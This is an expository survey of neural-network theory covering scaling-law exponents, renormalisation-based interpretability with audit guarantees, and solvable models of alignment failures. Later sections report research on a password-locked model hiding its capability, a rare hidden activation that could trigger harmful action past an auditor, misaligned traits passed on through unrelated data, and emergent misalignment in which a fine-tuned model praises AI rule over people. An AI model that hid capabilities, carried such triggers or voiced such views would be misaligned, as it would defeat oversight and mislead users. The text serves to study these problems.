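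Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed a theory of this kind in 2023. As *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) summarises it, the data contain discrete "quanta" whose frequencies follow a power law with exponent b. If each quantum also takes up a fixed number of parameters, the error falls with model size N as N^(−(b−1)), which ties the size exponent to the data exponent. A size exponent of 0.348 implies a data exponent of 0.348/1.348, or 0.26. That was close to the 0.28 in Hoffmann's original fit, but the corrected value is 0.37. The correction makes this simple version of the theory look worse, though a different assumption about how many examples each quantum takes to learn would change the relation between the exponents.

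### Rival accounts of the exponent

Yasaman Bahri and colleagues, among others, trace the exponent to the dimension of the data. A photograph of a face may have a million pixels, but if the face can only turn, tilt and change in brightness, three numbers describe every picture. With n examples spread over d such dimensions, the gaps between neighbours shrink as n^(−1/d). Halving the gaps takes 8 times the data in three dimensions and 1,024 times in ten. If the error is proportional to the gap raised to some power p, the exponent is p/d, so the error falls more slowly with added examples when the data have more dimensions.

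Blake Bordelon, Alexander Atanasov and Cengiz Pehlevan, and separately Elliot Paquette and colleagues, solved models in 2024 in which training time and network size each limit what the network can learn. In a kernel method, the error along component k shrinks as e^(−λₖt). If λₖ falls as k^(−a), then by time t the network has learned roughly the first t^(1/a) components, and the error falls as t^(−(b−1)/a). With b = 1.5 and a = 2, the error is inversely proportional to the fourth root of time but to the square root of size. The error is set by whichever of time, size and data allows the fewest components, so the theory can also predict how best to divide a fixed amount of computation. The theory's weakness is that its models are effectively linear with fixed features, whereas language models learn their features.

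A different explanation is that features interfere with one another in the network's representations. A language model seems to represent many more features than its hidden layers have dimensions, so the features' directions have to overlap. In a layer of width m, two random directions have an average squared overlap of 1/m. Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore argued in 2025 that this interference makes part of the loss inversely proportional to width, for a wide range of feature frequencies.

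Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, build on this to argue that the exponents of current language models are fixed and that the data mostly change the coefficients. They add a term that falls as 1/depth, because many layers do similar work and their errors average out, and another that falls as the inverse cube root of training time, because softmax makes the gradients shrink as predictions grow more confident. A transformer of width m and depth ℓ has about N = 12m²ℓ parameters, so if width and depth grow in proportion, both scale as N^(1/3) and the loss above the floor falls as N^(−1/3).

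When they fitted the time exponent freely for four Pythia models, they got values between 0.31 and 0.37. They concede that the Pythia evidence on width and depth is weaker because the models span a limited range of sizes. They also report that exponents of 1/3 fit the Farseer runs well, although the table above lists exponents from 0.13 to 0.27 for Farseer. Simon and colleagues wrote two months earlier that the observed exponents do not look like simple fractions.

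Training the same architecture on texts with very different statistics could help decide between these accounts. Theories based on the data would predict that the exponent changes, while Liu and Gore's theory would predict that only the coefficients change. Some evidence already suggests that power-law losses can arise without a power law in the data. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found them in networks trained on random walks over graphs with no explicit power-law structure.

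### Predicting the exponent from text

Cagnetta and colleagues came closest to predicting an exponent before measuring it. They used the correlation between tokens n places apart in a text, which falls roughly as n^(−β), and the uncertainty about the next token given the previous n, which approaches its floor as n^(−γ).

In a sample of P tokens, random noise in the measured correlations is about P^(−1/2). A correlation at distance n stands out from the noise only if n^(−β) is larger than that, so the model can make use of context up to a distance of about

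n* = P^(1/(2β))

If the model quickly learns to use everything within that distance, the loss above the floor is (n*)^(−γ), which equals P^(−γ/(2β)). The data exponent is therefore γ/(2β), with no free parameters to fit to the learning curve.

| Text | β | γ | Predicted exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (simple stories written by language models) | 0.88 | 0.325 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.94 | 0.265 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

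For TinyStories, 100 times the data should lengthen the usable context about 14-fold and cut the excess loss by a factor of 2.3. Cagnetta and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on both texts, and the measured learning curves agreed with the predictions over most of the range tested. In a more detailed test, they took the separate learning curve for the loss at each context length and rescaled it using β and γ. The rescaled curves fell approximately onto a single curve, as the theory predicts.

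Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the losses of trained networks at different context lengths, because counting every possible context is infeasible. The prediction therefore does not come from the text alone, though several architectures gave consistent values, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. The usable context in their experiments was only a few tens of tokens, whereas current models can process more than 100,000. The two predicted exponents also differ by only about one and a half times their combined uncertainty, so they are weak evidence that the exponent varies with the text.

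Liu and Gore reply that exponents of 0.14 to 0.19 describe only early training, before softmax dominates and the loss falls faster. The floor complicates this argument, since Cagnetta and colleagues treat it as negligible in their rescaling, and the fits with lower floors in the table of measured laws have data exponents of 0.16 and 0.20. Those runs used other texts, so the similarity to the 0.14 to 0.19 range may be a coincidence.

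Simon and colleagues count the work of Cagnetta and colleagues as progress but judge that no framework can yet robustly predict the exponents across realistic settings. That still seems right, because Cagnetta and colleagues' theory covers only the case where data are the bottleneck, and nobody has tested it near the scale of commercial models.

### From average loss to individual abilities

Even a perfect theory of the exponent would not predict when a model learns each skill. In the derivation above, the loss curve depends only on the list of strengths, so it would stay the same if arithmetic and Latin grammar swapped places. Two models with equal loss can therefore have different skills, and even different objectives.

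Individual abilities are much harder to forecast than the loss. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a study in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably. On the others, performance may jump suddenly, get worse with scale, or get worse and then recover. Scores are also noisy within a single training run. *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (2025) reports that the scores of a 13-billion-parameter model fluctuated throughout training in every category except translation.

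Some of the sudden jumps come from the way researchers score answers. Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long and the model gives each correct token the same probability:

| Probability of each correct token | Loss per token | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 60% |

A test that counts only whole answers would show almost no ability at first and then a rapid rise, even though the probabilities improve steadily. Similarly, accuracy in Marin's smaller models stayed near chance while the underlying probabilities improved smoothly. Marin therefore forecasts benchmark scores in two steps. It predicts the probability of the right answer from the amount of computation, then predicts accuracy from that probability, using a curve fitted to other models. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) also reports that averages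 over several tasks are easier to predict than many individual scores. But *Small-Scale Experiments* notes that better measures remove only part of the irregularity.

Loss predicts a model's abilities better when the training data stay the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* describes evidence that models trained on the same data have similar abilities at the same loss, even if their size, architecture or training settings differ. This fails for models trained on different data. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) compared open models and found that some with the same loss performed differently on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and on a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Training after pretraining weakens the link between loss and ability further. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that this later training can change a model's scores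 substantially with no change in pretraining computation.

Researchers can also measure a separate scaling law for each kind of text or behaviour. Kaplan and colleagues had found that the loss on other kinds of text, such as books, improved in parallel with the loss on the training text, so the gap stayed roughly constant. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) compared finer categories across 255 transformers and found that the gaps often change with scale. The gaps between academic subjects narrowed, while those between regional varieties of English shifted depending on how many people speak them. Risky behaviours related to capabilities and influence became more common with more pretraining, but adversarial ones did not. The largest of these models used a thousandth of the computation of Marin's largest run, so it is unclear whether the trends continue at larger scales.

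## What could renormalisation add to the reading of a network?

Scaling laws describe a language model with a few numbers and leave out almost everything about how it works. Researchers who look inside a model find far more detail than they can use, and they have no rule for what to ignore. Physicists had a similar problem with magnets and fluids, and they developed renormalisation to find out which details matter at a given scale. Some researchers hope it can do the same for networks, and even prove that the ignored details are harmless.

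### Blocks of spins

Think of a flat magnet as a large square grid of spins, each pointing up or down. Neighbouring spins tend to line up. The coupling K measures how strong this tendency is relative to the temperature, so a hot magnet has a small K. One step of renormalisation goes like this:

1. Divide the grid into blocks of two by two spins, and replace each block with one spin that points the way most of its members do.
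2. Average over all the ways the spins inside the blocks could be arranged, to find how strongly the new spins affect one another.
3. Shrink the picture until the new spins are as close together as the old ones were.

The result is another grid of spins with a new coupling K′, and one can repeat the step. Working out K′ exactly is hard, because each step also creates weak couplings between more distant spins. A well-known approximation by Migdal and Kadanoff, which thins out the spins instead of taking majorities, keeps only the coupling between neighbours:

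K′ = ½ ln cosh(4K)

Two magnets that start out almost alike then become very different:

| Steps | K of the hotter magnet | K of the colder magnet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| 6 | 0.21 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 0.10 | 0.75 |

After eight steps, each spin stands for 65,536 of the original ones. In the hotter magnet, these large blocks hardly affect one another, so they point in random directions and the material is not magnetic. In the colder magnet, they line up. A step changes nothing at K = 0.305, and this fixed point marks the phase transition between the two behaviours. The true value for this grid is 0.441, so the approximation is crude, but it gets the pattern right.

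Near the fixed point, each step multiplies the distance between K and 0.305 by about 1.7. Physicists call a quantity relevant if it grows with each step and irrelevant if it shrinks. Most details of a magnet, such as the exact arrangement of its atoms, are irrelevant. Magnets that differ only in such details flow to the same fixed point and follow the same laws near their transitions. This is called universality, and it extends to fluids near the point where liquid and gas become indistinguishable.

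### Signals in deep random networks

In a network, depth can play the part of scale, because each layer turns one description of the input into another. In 2016 Ben Poole and colleagues, and then Samuel Schoenholz and colleagues, worked out what happens to two similar inputs on their way through many wide layers of random weights. Each layer multiplies the squared distance between the two representations by about

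χ = σ² ⟨φ′(h)²⟩

Here σ² is the variance of the starting weights times the width, φ′ is the slope of the nonlinearity, and the brackets denote an average over the neurons' summed inputs h. If χ is 0.9, the network is in the ordered phase. Fifty layers shrink the squared distance between two inputs to 0.5% of its original value, so the network's responses to them are nearly identical. If χ is 1.1, the network is in the chaotic phase, and a small squared distance grows more than a hundredfold over fifty layers, until similar inputs look almost unrelated. The error signals that travel backwards in training shrink or explode at the same rate.

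In the ordered phase, a difference between inputs survives for about −1/ln χ layers, which is 9.5 layers for χ = 0.9 and about 100 for χ = 0.99. Schoenholz and colleagues found that random networks much deeper than this could not be trained. A very deep network of this kind therefore has to start close to the critical point, χ = 1.

These results hold for infinite width. Roberts and Yaida, whose textbook grew out of research with the mathematician Boris Hanin, worked out the corrections for finite networks. A deep linear network with random weights shows where the corrections come from. Let q be the average squared signal in a layer of n neurons, and set the weights to the critical point, so that q stays the same on average. Given q, every signal in the next layer is a random draw from a bell curve with variance q. The new average square is therefore q times a random factor with mean 1 and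 variance 2/n. After L layers, the variance of q, relative to the square of its mean, is

(1 + 2/n)^L − 1 ≈ 2L/n

Networks with five layers of 100 neurons and fifty layers of 1,000 both have a relative variance in signal strength of about 0.10, so signal strength typically differs from one random network to another by about 32%. With 1,000 layers of 1,000 neurons, the relative variance is 6.4, and the average signal strength is a poor estimate for any particular network.

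All the neurons in a layer share the same q, so a strong signal in one makes strong signals in the others more likely. Roberts describes these interactions as disappearing at infinite width, which he calls a generally unstable fixed point because adding layers moves a finite-width network away from it. The ratio of depth to width measures the size of the finite-width corrections, and the theory stops working when that ratio is no longer small.

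The same expansion applies to training. At infinite width it gives the NTK limit, and the first correction lets the features change slightly. With this correction, the trained network behaves almost like a kernel method that uses the average of the network's kernels before and after training.

GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, has 12 layers of width 768, so its depth-to-width ratio is about 0.016. If the theory carried over directly to transformers, the corrections would be tiny. But a network that learns no features, even with small corrections, is a poor starting point for describing networks that learn a great deal. *Introducing PIRAMID*, a statement by a physics-based interpretability research group, lists this approach among those that could not explain how deep networks build complex behaviour from simpler parts.

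### Other things to average over

James Halverson, Anindita Maiti and Keegan Stoner (2021) used field theory to treat a network's output as a field over all possible inputs. A field has a value at every point, as temperature does in a room. At infinite width, the outputs of random networks follow a Gaussian distribution. A finite width N adds interaction terms, whose strength is about 1/N for the fourth power of the output and 1/N² for the sixth. The scale in this theory is the range or resolution of the inputs. If the input images are blurred or their range of brightness is restricted, the interaction strengths have to change to match.

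Jessica Howard, Ro Jefferson, Anindita Maiti and Zohar Ringel (2024) instead removed patterns that the network has too little data to learn. They studied very wide networks with fixed features, in which each pattern is an eigenvector of a kernel. With n examples and noise of variance σ² in the answers, a network cannot learn a pattern whose eigenvalue is well below σ²/n. Such a pattern acts as extra noise. They therefore removed these patterns one by one, starting with the smallest eigenvalue, and in the simplest version added each eigenvalue to the noise variance.

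Suppose the eigenvalues are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, with 100 examples and noise of 0.1. The procedure raises the noise to 0.136 and stops with 27 patterns left, because the 27th eigenvalue, 0.00137, is just above 0.136/100. The remaining theory makes nearly the same predictions with 27 patterns as the original makes with infinitely many. According to *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026), this method can predict the power-law fall in error on many real data sets.

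These theories use depth, input resolution and learnability as their scales, and nobody knows how the three are related. *Renormalization Redux*, an earlier online essay by Greenspan and a co-author, acknowledges this.

### A guarantee about what is left out

Greenspan and colleagues want interpretability tools that borrow the discipline of renormalisation, though they do not claim that networks are renormalisable in the strict sense. One popular tool today, the sparse autoencoder, breaks a network's hidden activity into a dictionary of simpler features. With a larger dictionary, a feature for "scientist" may split into separate ones for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. A larger dictionary therefore seems to give finer resolution, but researchers have no principled way to choose the resolution or to know what they miss.

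On their proposal, a coarse-graining scheme needs three inputs:

- a set of features, such as directions in hidden activity or eigenvectors of a kernel
- a scale that orders them from coarse to fine, with a cutoff
- one or more observables, which are measurable quantities such as a safety score, each with a tolerated error ε

It should return a shorter list of features, a ranking of them by their effect on the observables, and a limit on the influence of everything it discards. In CoinRun, for example, the observable could be the share of levels in which the agent misses the coin, with a tolerance of one percentage point. Let c be the part of the hidden activity that the scheme keeps and d the part it discards. The guarantee for an observable X is then

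|X(c, d) − X(c, d′)| ≤ ε

for all values d and d′ within an allowed range. Physicists call the underlying property separation of scales. It holds in many materials because particles affect mainly their neighbours, which limits how far the influence of a small detail can spread.

Such a guarantee would go beyond the typical-case predictions of most physics-style theories. An auditor could use it without a full account of the network, ignoring the discarded part even if someone had hidden something in it. Greenspan and colleagues think a probabilistic version, in which the discarded details are only very unlikely to matter, is reasonably achievable. They regard a strict limit as the ideal and expect to reach it first in toy models. *Statistical physics for ambitious interpretability*, an account of a workshop held in April 2026, also describes the aim as high-confidence statistical guarantees.

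### Experiments so far

Most experiments have tested whether networks coarse-grain at all. In *Rank Collapse, Fixed Points, and the Renormalization Group Structure*, Haggi-Mani and Rish (2026) trained small six-block networks on random sequences built from 16 distinct symbols. A symbol's influence lasted about 5 steps in some sequences and about 30 in others. They estimated how many directions the hidden representations effectively used. This number fell from 14.4 before the first block to 1.7 after the last with short-memory sequences, but did not fall with long-memory ones.

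They conclude that the network discards only what is irrelevant to its task. This is hard to accept, because the network had no attention and processed each position separately. As they acknowledge, it could not have used the long memory even if that would have helped. The two kinds of sequence also differed in how evenly they used the symbols. Averaging the representations over each sequence before measuring them would have shown a 6.5-fold compression for the long-memory sequences and reversed the conclusion.

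In a more convincing follow-up, *Relevant and Irrelevant*, Haggi-Mani and Rish (2026) added attention and asked whether it was a relevant change in the physicist's sense. Attention barely changed the loss or the final representations for short-memory sequences, but for long-memory sequences it lowered the loss and reorganised the representations, mostly in the first layer. Whether attention is relevant therefore depends on the data. But their formula assumes that attention causes only a small shift, so it breaks down in the long-memory case, where attention matters most.

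*Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026) applies the block-spin method to grokking. It groups 500 neurons into 250 blocks and tracks two couplings across 65 combinations of training time and weight decay. Both couplings were relevant, so the test does not show that any detail can safely be dropped.

Several people who wrote the proposal now lead PIRAMID, and their tools have had some success. *PIRAMID progress and plans* reports that the leading directions of a trained network's neural tangent kernel match the waves the network uses for modular addition. Deleting the matching directions in the weights hurt accuracy far more than deleting random ones. In Google's small language model Gemma-3-270M, the kernel's directions also matched grammatical features better than the directions of highest variance did.

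Another of the group's methods looks for small weight changes that have large effects on behaviour. In a version of Llama3-70B that performed well only when given a password, the method recovered 85% of the hidden performance without the password. This is useful for auditing, but the group says the method sacrifices completeness so that it needs less data. The ε guarantee requires completeness because it covers everything the method did not find. No published experiment seems to have established such a guarantee for a trained network.

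### Neighbours, correlations and a tiger

Physicists use the distance between atoms in a magnet to decide which spins to group. Hidden neurons have no such distance, since their order is arbitrary. A field theorist who commented on *Renormalization Redux* asked what the cutoff was for a neural network and what justified it. The reply suggested the ratio of depth to width and a scale set by the data, but agreed that how the two fit together still had to be worked out.

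One can also define closeness by what the network does, for instance by treating two inputs as close if the kernel hardly distinguishes them. *Statistical localization in disordered systems, and dreaming of more realistic interpretability endpoints* points out that some very complicated physical systems have provable and robust forms of locality, and expresses the hope, so far unrealised, that a formal definition of interpretability can build on them. A poor choice of distance would give a coarse description in which everything still affects everything else.

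Another limitation of near-Gaussian theories is that they capture only correlations. If two neurons have random, independent signals of +1 or −1, and a third neuron's signal is always their product, then no pair is correlated. A Gaussian description would treat all three as independent noise, although any two determine the third. *Renormalization Redux* cites promising results on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, but warns that they are unlikely to extend much further. It calls Gaussian methods' ability to learn MNIST an accident, and proposes using these methods mainly for whatever remains after a better interpretation has explained the main structure. That helps only if the remainder contains no rule like the one linking the three neurons.

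A reader of the essay compared the problem to predicting a tiger's behaviour from a complete chemical record of the animal, cut into tiny cubes and shuffled. A physicist could work out the tiger's temperature and average composition, but the reader asked how the theory would discover cells and tissues, or put the tiger back together. The reader added that other interpretability methods might not get far either.

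Proponents of renormalisation answered that they do not want to assume networks are uniform, and that physics has successfully described many materials that are not. To describe a metal with impurities, physicists first develop a theory of the regular metal, then treat the few impurities nearest to the point of interest individually and average over the distant ones as noise. By analogy, one could explain a particular behaviour of a network with a few specific circuits and a renormalised background that represents all the others.

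This is a good answer for a network that is mostly regular with a few special parts, but in a tiger almost every part is special. The method also requires knowing which impurities are near, which brings back the problem of the missing distance. If researchers choose the circuits by looking for those that affect the behaviour, they have already done much of the interpretation, and the theory contributes by showing that the rest can be averaged.

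### What the discarded directions might hold

Variance is the simplest way to rank directions in a network's hidden activity, but it is a poor measure of how much they matter to the network's predictions. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) found that 2 of GPT-2's 768 directions held 90% of the variance partway through the network, but keeping only the high-variance directions ruined its predictions. Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, found the same at the final layer. Keeping only the top 32 directions, which held 99% of the variance, raised the model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 29 to 269, while removing the variation along the top two did not raise it.

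Part of this is a quirk of GPT-2. According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), leaving out the first position of each text cuts the top direction's share of the variance from 97% to 4% in GPT-2, while the share stays at 88% in Pythia-160M. But Quemy also tested models whose final-layer variance was spread over many directions. All six models needed 70% to 90% of their width to keep perplexity within 5% of normal, so a scheme can discard little if the observable is everything a model predicts.

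Ranking directions by their effect on the output works better than ranking them by variance. Quemy shifted GPT-2's final hidden state by the same small amount along different directions. The directions chosen for their effect changed the predictions about ten times as much as random ones, and the high-variance directions changed them less than random ones. But this ranking is still an average over ordinary text, and discarding directions affects rare words most. Eight dimensions were enough for a typical common word, while a typical rare one needed more than 128.

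Dangerous behaviour may be much rarer than a rare word. Suppose the activation along a direction is zero except on one input in a million, where it is 10 and triggers a harmful action. Its variance is 0.0001, compared with 1 for an ordinary direction, so a ranking by variance would put it near the bottom. Its average effect on predictions could also be very small. Greenspan and colleagues include a similar case among the ways their approach could fail. Physicists call a quantity "dangerously irrelevant" if it shrinks under coarse-graining but still has a decisive effect at large scales.

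A useful guarantee would have to rule this out. The observable would have to measure the harmful action itself, and the allowed range of disturbances would have to include that jump to 10, even if it never occurred in the test data. A guarantee might be easier to give for a narrow observable. Quemy found that six coordinates from a middle layer of GPT-2 could predict 72% of the variation in the model's uncertainty about the next word, but a good average fit does not limit how much the other directions can affect the observable. Greenspan and colleagues suggest checking a scheme by disturbing the discarded directions and measuring whether the observable moves. This test can disprove a guarantee, but passing it is not proof because the test could miss the single direction that matters.

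## Are there solvable models of the failures alignment is about?

Renormalisation might one day show that the parts of a network an auditor ignores cannot cause harm, but it would not explain how harmful behaviour develops. Theorists have solved models of several failures that worry alignment researchers, such as reliance on misleading cues, learning from poor rewards and copying the errors of a weak supervisor. The models are tiny, so their usefulness depends largely on whether their predictions hold in real networks.

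### A proxy that outweighs the intended cue

Suppose a linear network has to output a number z and receives it twice. The intended input equals z, and a proxy equals 3z. Any weights with w₁ + 3w₂ = 1 fit the training data perfectly. But all the inputs lie in the direction (1, 3), so every training step moves the weights in that direction, and a network that starts near zero ends at w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 0.3. If the intended input later carries a value c and the proxy a different value p, the output is

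0.1 × c + 0.3 × 3p = 0.1c + 0.9p

The network takes 90% of its answer from the proxy, as the kernel in the coin-and-wall model did. Extra linear layers do not change this if all the weights start small. If the proxy is *a* times as large as the intended input, its share is *a*²/(1 + *a*²), because its size affects both how fast its weight grows and how much that weight adds to the output.

Now let the proxy take an unrelated value in 2% of the training examples. A network trained for long enough will then use only the intended input. For a one-layer network that starts at zero, training goes like this:

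| Time | Loss remaining | Share of c in the output | Share of p in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.13 | 0.86 |
| 20 | 0.8% | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 0% | 0.97 | 0.02 |

By time 1 the loss has fallen by 97%, and an engineer watching only the loss might well stop training then. Unlearning the proxy takes about 280 times as long as learning it.

### When one feature starves another

Classifiers are usually trained with cross-entropy, a loss based on the probability the network gives to the right answer, and this can make the problem worse. An example that the network classifies correctly by a margin m changes the weights in proportion to 1/(1 + e^m), which is 0.5 at m = 0 but only 0.007 at m = 5. Once a proxy produces confident correct answers, the examples barely change the weights, so the network learns little else. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named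 this effect "gradient starvation".

In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) analysed this effect for two overlapping features in the NTK regime. They proved that strengthening the stronger feature lowers the trained network's response to the weaker one. From their equations, they also suggested a remedy: replacing weight decay with a penalty on the square of the network's outputs.

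They tested this penalty on coloured images of handwritten digits. The network had to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of training images but only 10% of test images. Because a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, no method could be expected to exceed 75% accuracy. Test accuracy was 23.7% with ordinary training, 68.4% with the penalty, and 73.0% with training without colour. The penalised network had still learned the colour cue, but it relied on colour less, so the digit's shape could outweigh it.

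The penalty also helped a larger network classify hair colour in photographs of celebrities. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training images, and accuracy on the worst-classified group rose from 40% to 83%. However, Pezeshki and colleagues used the test conditions to tune the penalty for the digits, and the photographs needed a modified version with four tuned settings. Such tuning would be hard for an engineer who does not know which cue is misleading.

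### Availability and a harder rule

A network can also rely more on a cue that predicts the label less well than the intended one. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish how well a cue predicts the label from how easily the network can extract it, which they call availability. In artificial data, networks relied too heavily on a cue that was right 85% of the time when it was 64 times as large as one that was right 90% of the time, and deeper networks did so more. The image network ResNet-18 likewise relied more on the larger of two coloured shapes, even when the smaller one predicted the label better. It also identified birds in photographs with misleading backgrounds more accurately when the researchers made the backgrounds less prominent.

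Hermann and colleagues also proved, using the NTK, that ReLU networks are biased towards available cues and linear networks are not. The linear result appears to conflict with the two-cue example only because they measure bias differently. In their simplified linear case, the network can learn only one function of its inputs, so rescaling a cue changes only the size of the answers, which doesn't affect their measure. For equally reliable cues of sizes 1 and 3, that function also gives the larger cue 90% of the weight. Their linear networks showed little bias in experiments too, probably because the cues were noisy and wrong on different examples, so the networks could learn from the data how much weight to give each.

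Kernel theories leave out feature learning, but in at least one model a network that learns features still favors a shortcut over the intended cue. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, studied a two-layer ReLU network with d inputs, each +1 or −1. The correct label depends on whether the first two inputs are equal, and the third input usually matches the label. They proved that the network learns this shortcut first and exponentially fast. If the shortcut fails in a share of examples well below 1/log d, the network ends up right on nearly all examples where the shortcut works and wrong on nearly all the others. This happens even with enough data to learn the real rule if the shortcut were absent.

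The result fits their simulations of small networks. They also have preliminary evidence that when the shortcut instead fails at a fixed rate, the network eventually learns the rule in a separate group of neurons, without forgetting the shortcut.

In singular learning theory, a Bayesian learner with little data can prefer a simple solution to a more accurate one. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland et al., 2025) points out that the simple solution could be misaligned and the accurate one aligned, so training might go wrong even when the data contain no misleading cue. If the simple solution's loss is higher by 0.001 and its learning coefficient is lower by 50, the learner would prefer it until it had seen about 670,000 examples. Such a failure is a theoretical possibility, not an observed case, and the argument depends on the disputed assumption that SGD favours the same solutions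 as a Bayesian learner.

### Learning from rewards

An agent that learns from rewards has less to go on, because nobody tells it which of its decisions were right. Patel, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *The RL Perceptron*, extended the teacher–student perceptron to this case. In each episode the student makes T yes-or-no decisions, and the teacher defines the right ones. The student gets a reward r if all T are right and a penalty q otherwise, with the learning rate included in both numbers. If the length of the student's weights stays fixed, their equations for its overlap R with the teacher reduce to

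dR/dt = (r + q)(1 − R²)P^(T−1)/√(2π) − R[(r² − q²)P^T + q²]/(2T)

Here P = 1 − arccos(R)/π is the chance of getting a single decision right. The first term moves the student towards the teacher, and the second comes from the noise in its updates. For 13 decisions and a reward of 1, the student can settle at these error rates:

| Penalty | Errors per decision |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9% |
| 0.3 | 9% or 48% |
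| 1 | 50% |

At a penalty of 0.3, the result depends on the starting weights, and a random start almost always leads to the bad outcome. Patel and colleagues call this the "hybrid-hard" phase, which covers penalties from about 0.25 to 0.73 with these settings. A random student fails 8,191 of every 8,192 episodes, so it is penalized almost every time and gets very little information about which decisions were wrong. A small penalty can still speed up learning.

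If a reward requires only 10 right decisions out of 13, a random student earns it in 4.6% of episodes instead of 0.01%, so it starts learning much sooner. But it ends up less accurate, because the reward also reinforces some wrong decisions. The same trade-off appeared in a modified version of the video game Bossfight, in which agents had to dodge projectiles. Agents with four lives learned faster, but agents with one life eventually played better. In Pong, stricter conditions also slowed learning, but training ended before the strictest could overtake the others. Neither experiment tested the predicted phases.

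A lenient reward is a mild case of rewarding the wrong thing. But the model contains no second goal for the student to pursue, and the student's decisions do not affect what it sees next. The model describes an agent that makes more mistakes, whereas the CoinRun agent was skilful but ran to the wrong place.

### Students that outdo their teachers

People may have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied a stand-in for this problem by fine-tuning GPT-4 on answers from the much weaker GPT-2. The fine-tuned GPT-4 outperformed GPT-2 and did about as well as GPT-3.5. The researchers called this weak-to-strong generalisation.

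A short calculation shows how it can happen. Suppose the teacher is the best fit that its limited features allow, and that its squared error is a fraction ε of the target's variance. Its answer then consists of (1 − ε) times the correct answer plus unrelated errors with a variance of ε(1 − ε). The total error is

ε² + ε(1 − ε) = ε

A student that learned only the correct part would have an error of ε². If the teacher's error were 0.1, the student's would be 0.01.

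*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) shows when a student can get this far. The networks have fixed random features, and the student is infinitely wide. The student learns a simple target quickly and the teacher's scattered errors slowly, so stopping training at the right time avoids most of the errors. With further training, the student eventually reproduces the teacher. No stopping time brings the error below ε², and the error may stay above ε² when the target mixes simple and complex patterns, because the patterns need different stopping times. The paper's formulas rest partly on an unproved approximation, but they closely match simulations.

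Other theories give different mechanisms. *High-dimensional Analysis of Knowledge Distillation* (Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues, 2024) found that a student with more parameters than examples can learn better from a weak teacher than from correct labels, if the teacher ignores features that are better left out. But the student's error falls with the same power of the amount of data in both cases. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) showed that the exponent can improve when the student is also trained with a penalty on large weights, but not if the teacher was already optimally tuned.

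Ildiz and colleagues also experimented with real images, fine-tuning a pretrained ResNet-50 on labels from small three-layer networks. It outperformed the small networks but did worse than a ResNet-50 trained on the correct labels. They attribute this shortfall to the small networks not ignoring the features they should have.

These results offer only limited reassurance about alignment. In the random-feature model, the teacher's errors are scattered, so the student learns them late. Human supervisors also make systematic errors, such as preferring confident answers to accurate ones. If such an error forms a simple, strong pattern, the same theory implies that the student will learn it early, so stopping training early will not remove it. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) studies a setup closer to the case people worry about, with a linear teacher that can only guess on hard examples and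 a nonlinear student that can represent the full solution.

### Traits passed on through unrelated data

A student can also inherit a trait that its teacher's answers do not seem to contain. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues told a GPT-4.1 nano model that it loved owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned another copy of the model on those numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the second copy named the owl over 60% of the time, up from 12% before the fine-tuning. Misaligned behaviour spread in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

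They also proved a theorem that explains part of this. Suppose a teacher and a student start from the same weights, and training moves the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. The student then takes one small step to imitate the teacher's output on any input x. To first order, that step is

η (∇f(x) · Δ) ∇f(x)

and its product with Δ is η(∇f(x) · Δ)². A square is never negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever x is about. If Δ came from a gradient step that taught the teacher a trait, imitation cannot weaken that trait in the student to first order, and will usually strengthen it. If the two start from different weights, their outputs already differ for other reasons, and the argument fails.

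The experiments fit this condition. The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. In a test with handwritten digits, a small student network that started from the same weights as its teacher learned to recognise more than half the digits. It learned this by imitating the teacher's outputs on images of pure noise, and those outputs were unrelated to the digits.

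The theorem gives the direction of the effect but not its size, which could be tiny. It also covers only one training step, whereas the experiments used many. In the owl experiment, the teacher differed from the original model in its prompt, not its weights, so the theorem does not directly apply.

### Broad misbehaviour after narrow fine-tuning

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that contained security flaws and didn't tell the user about them. The model then gave misaligned answers, including praise for AI ruling over people, to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The effect did not appear when the training prompts asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class.

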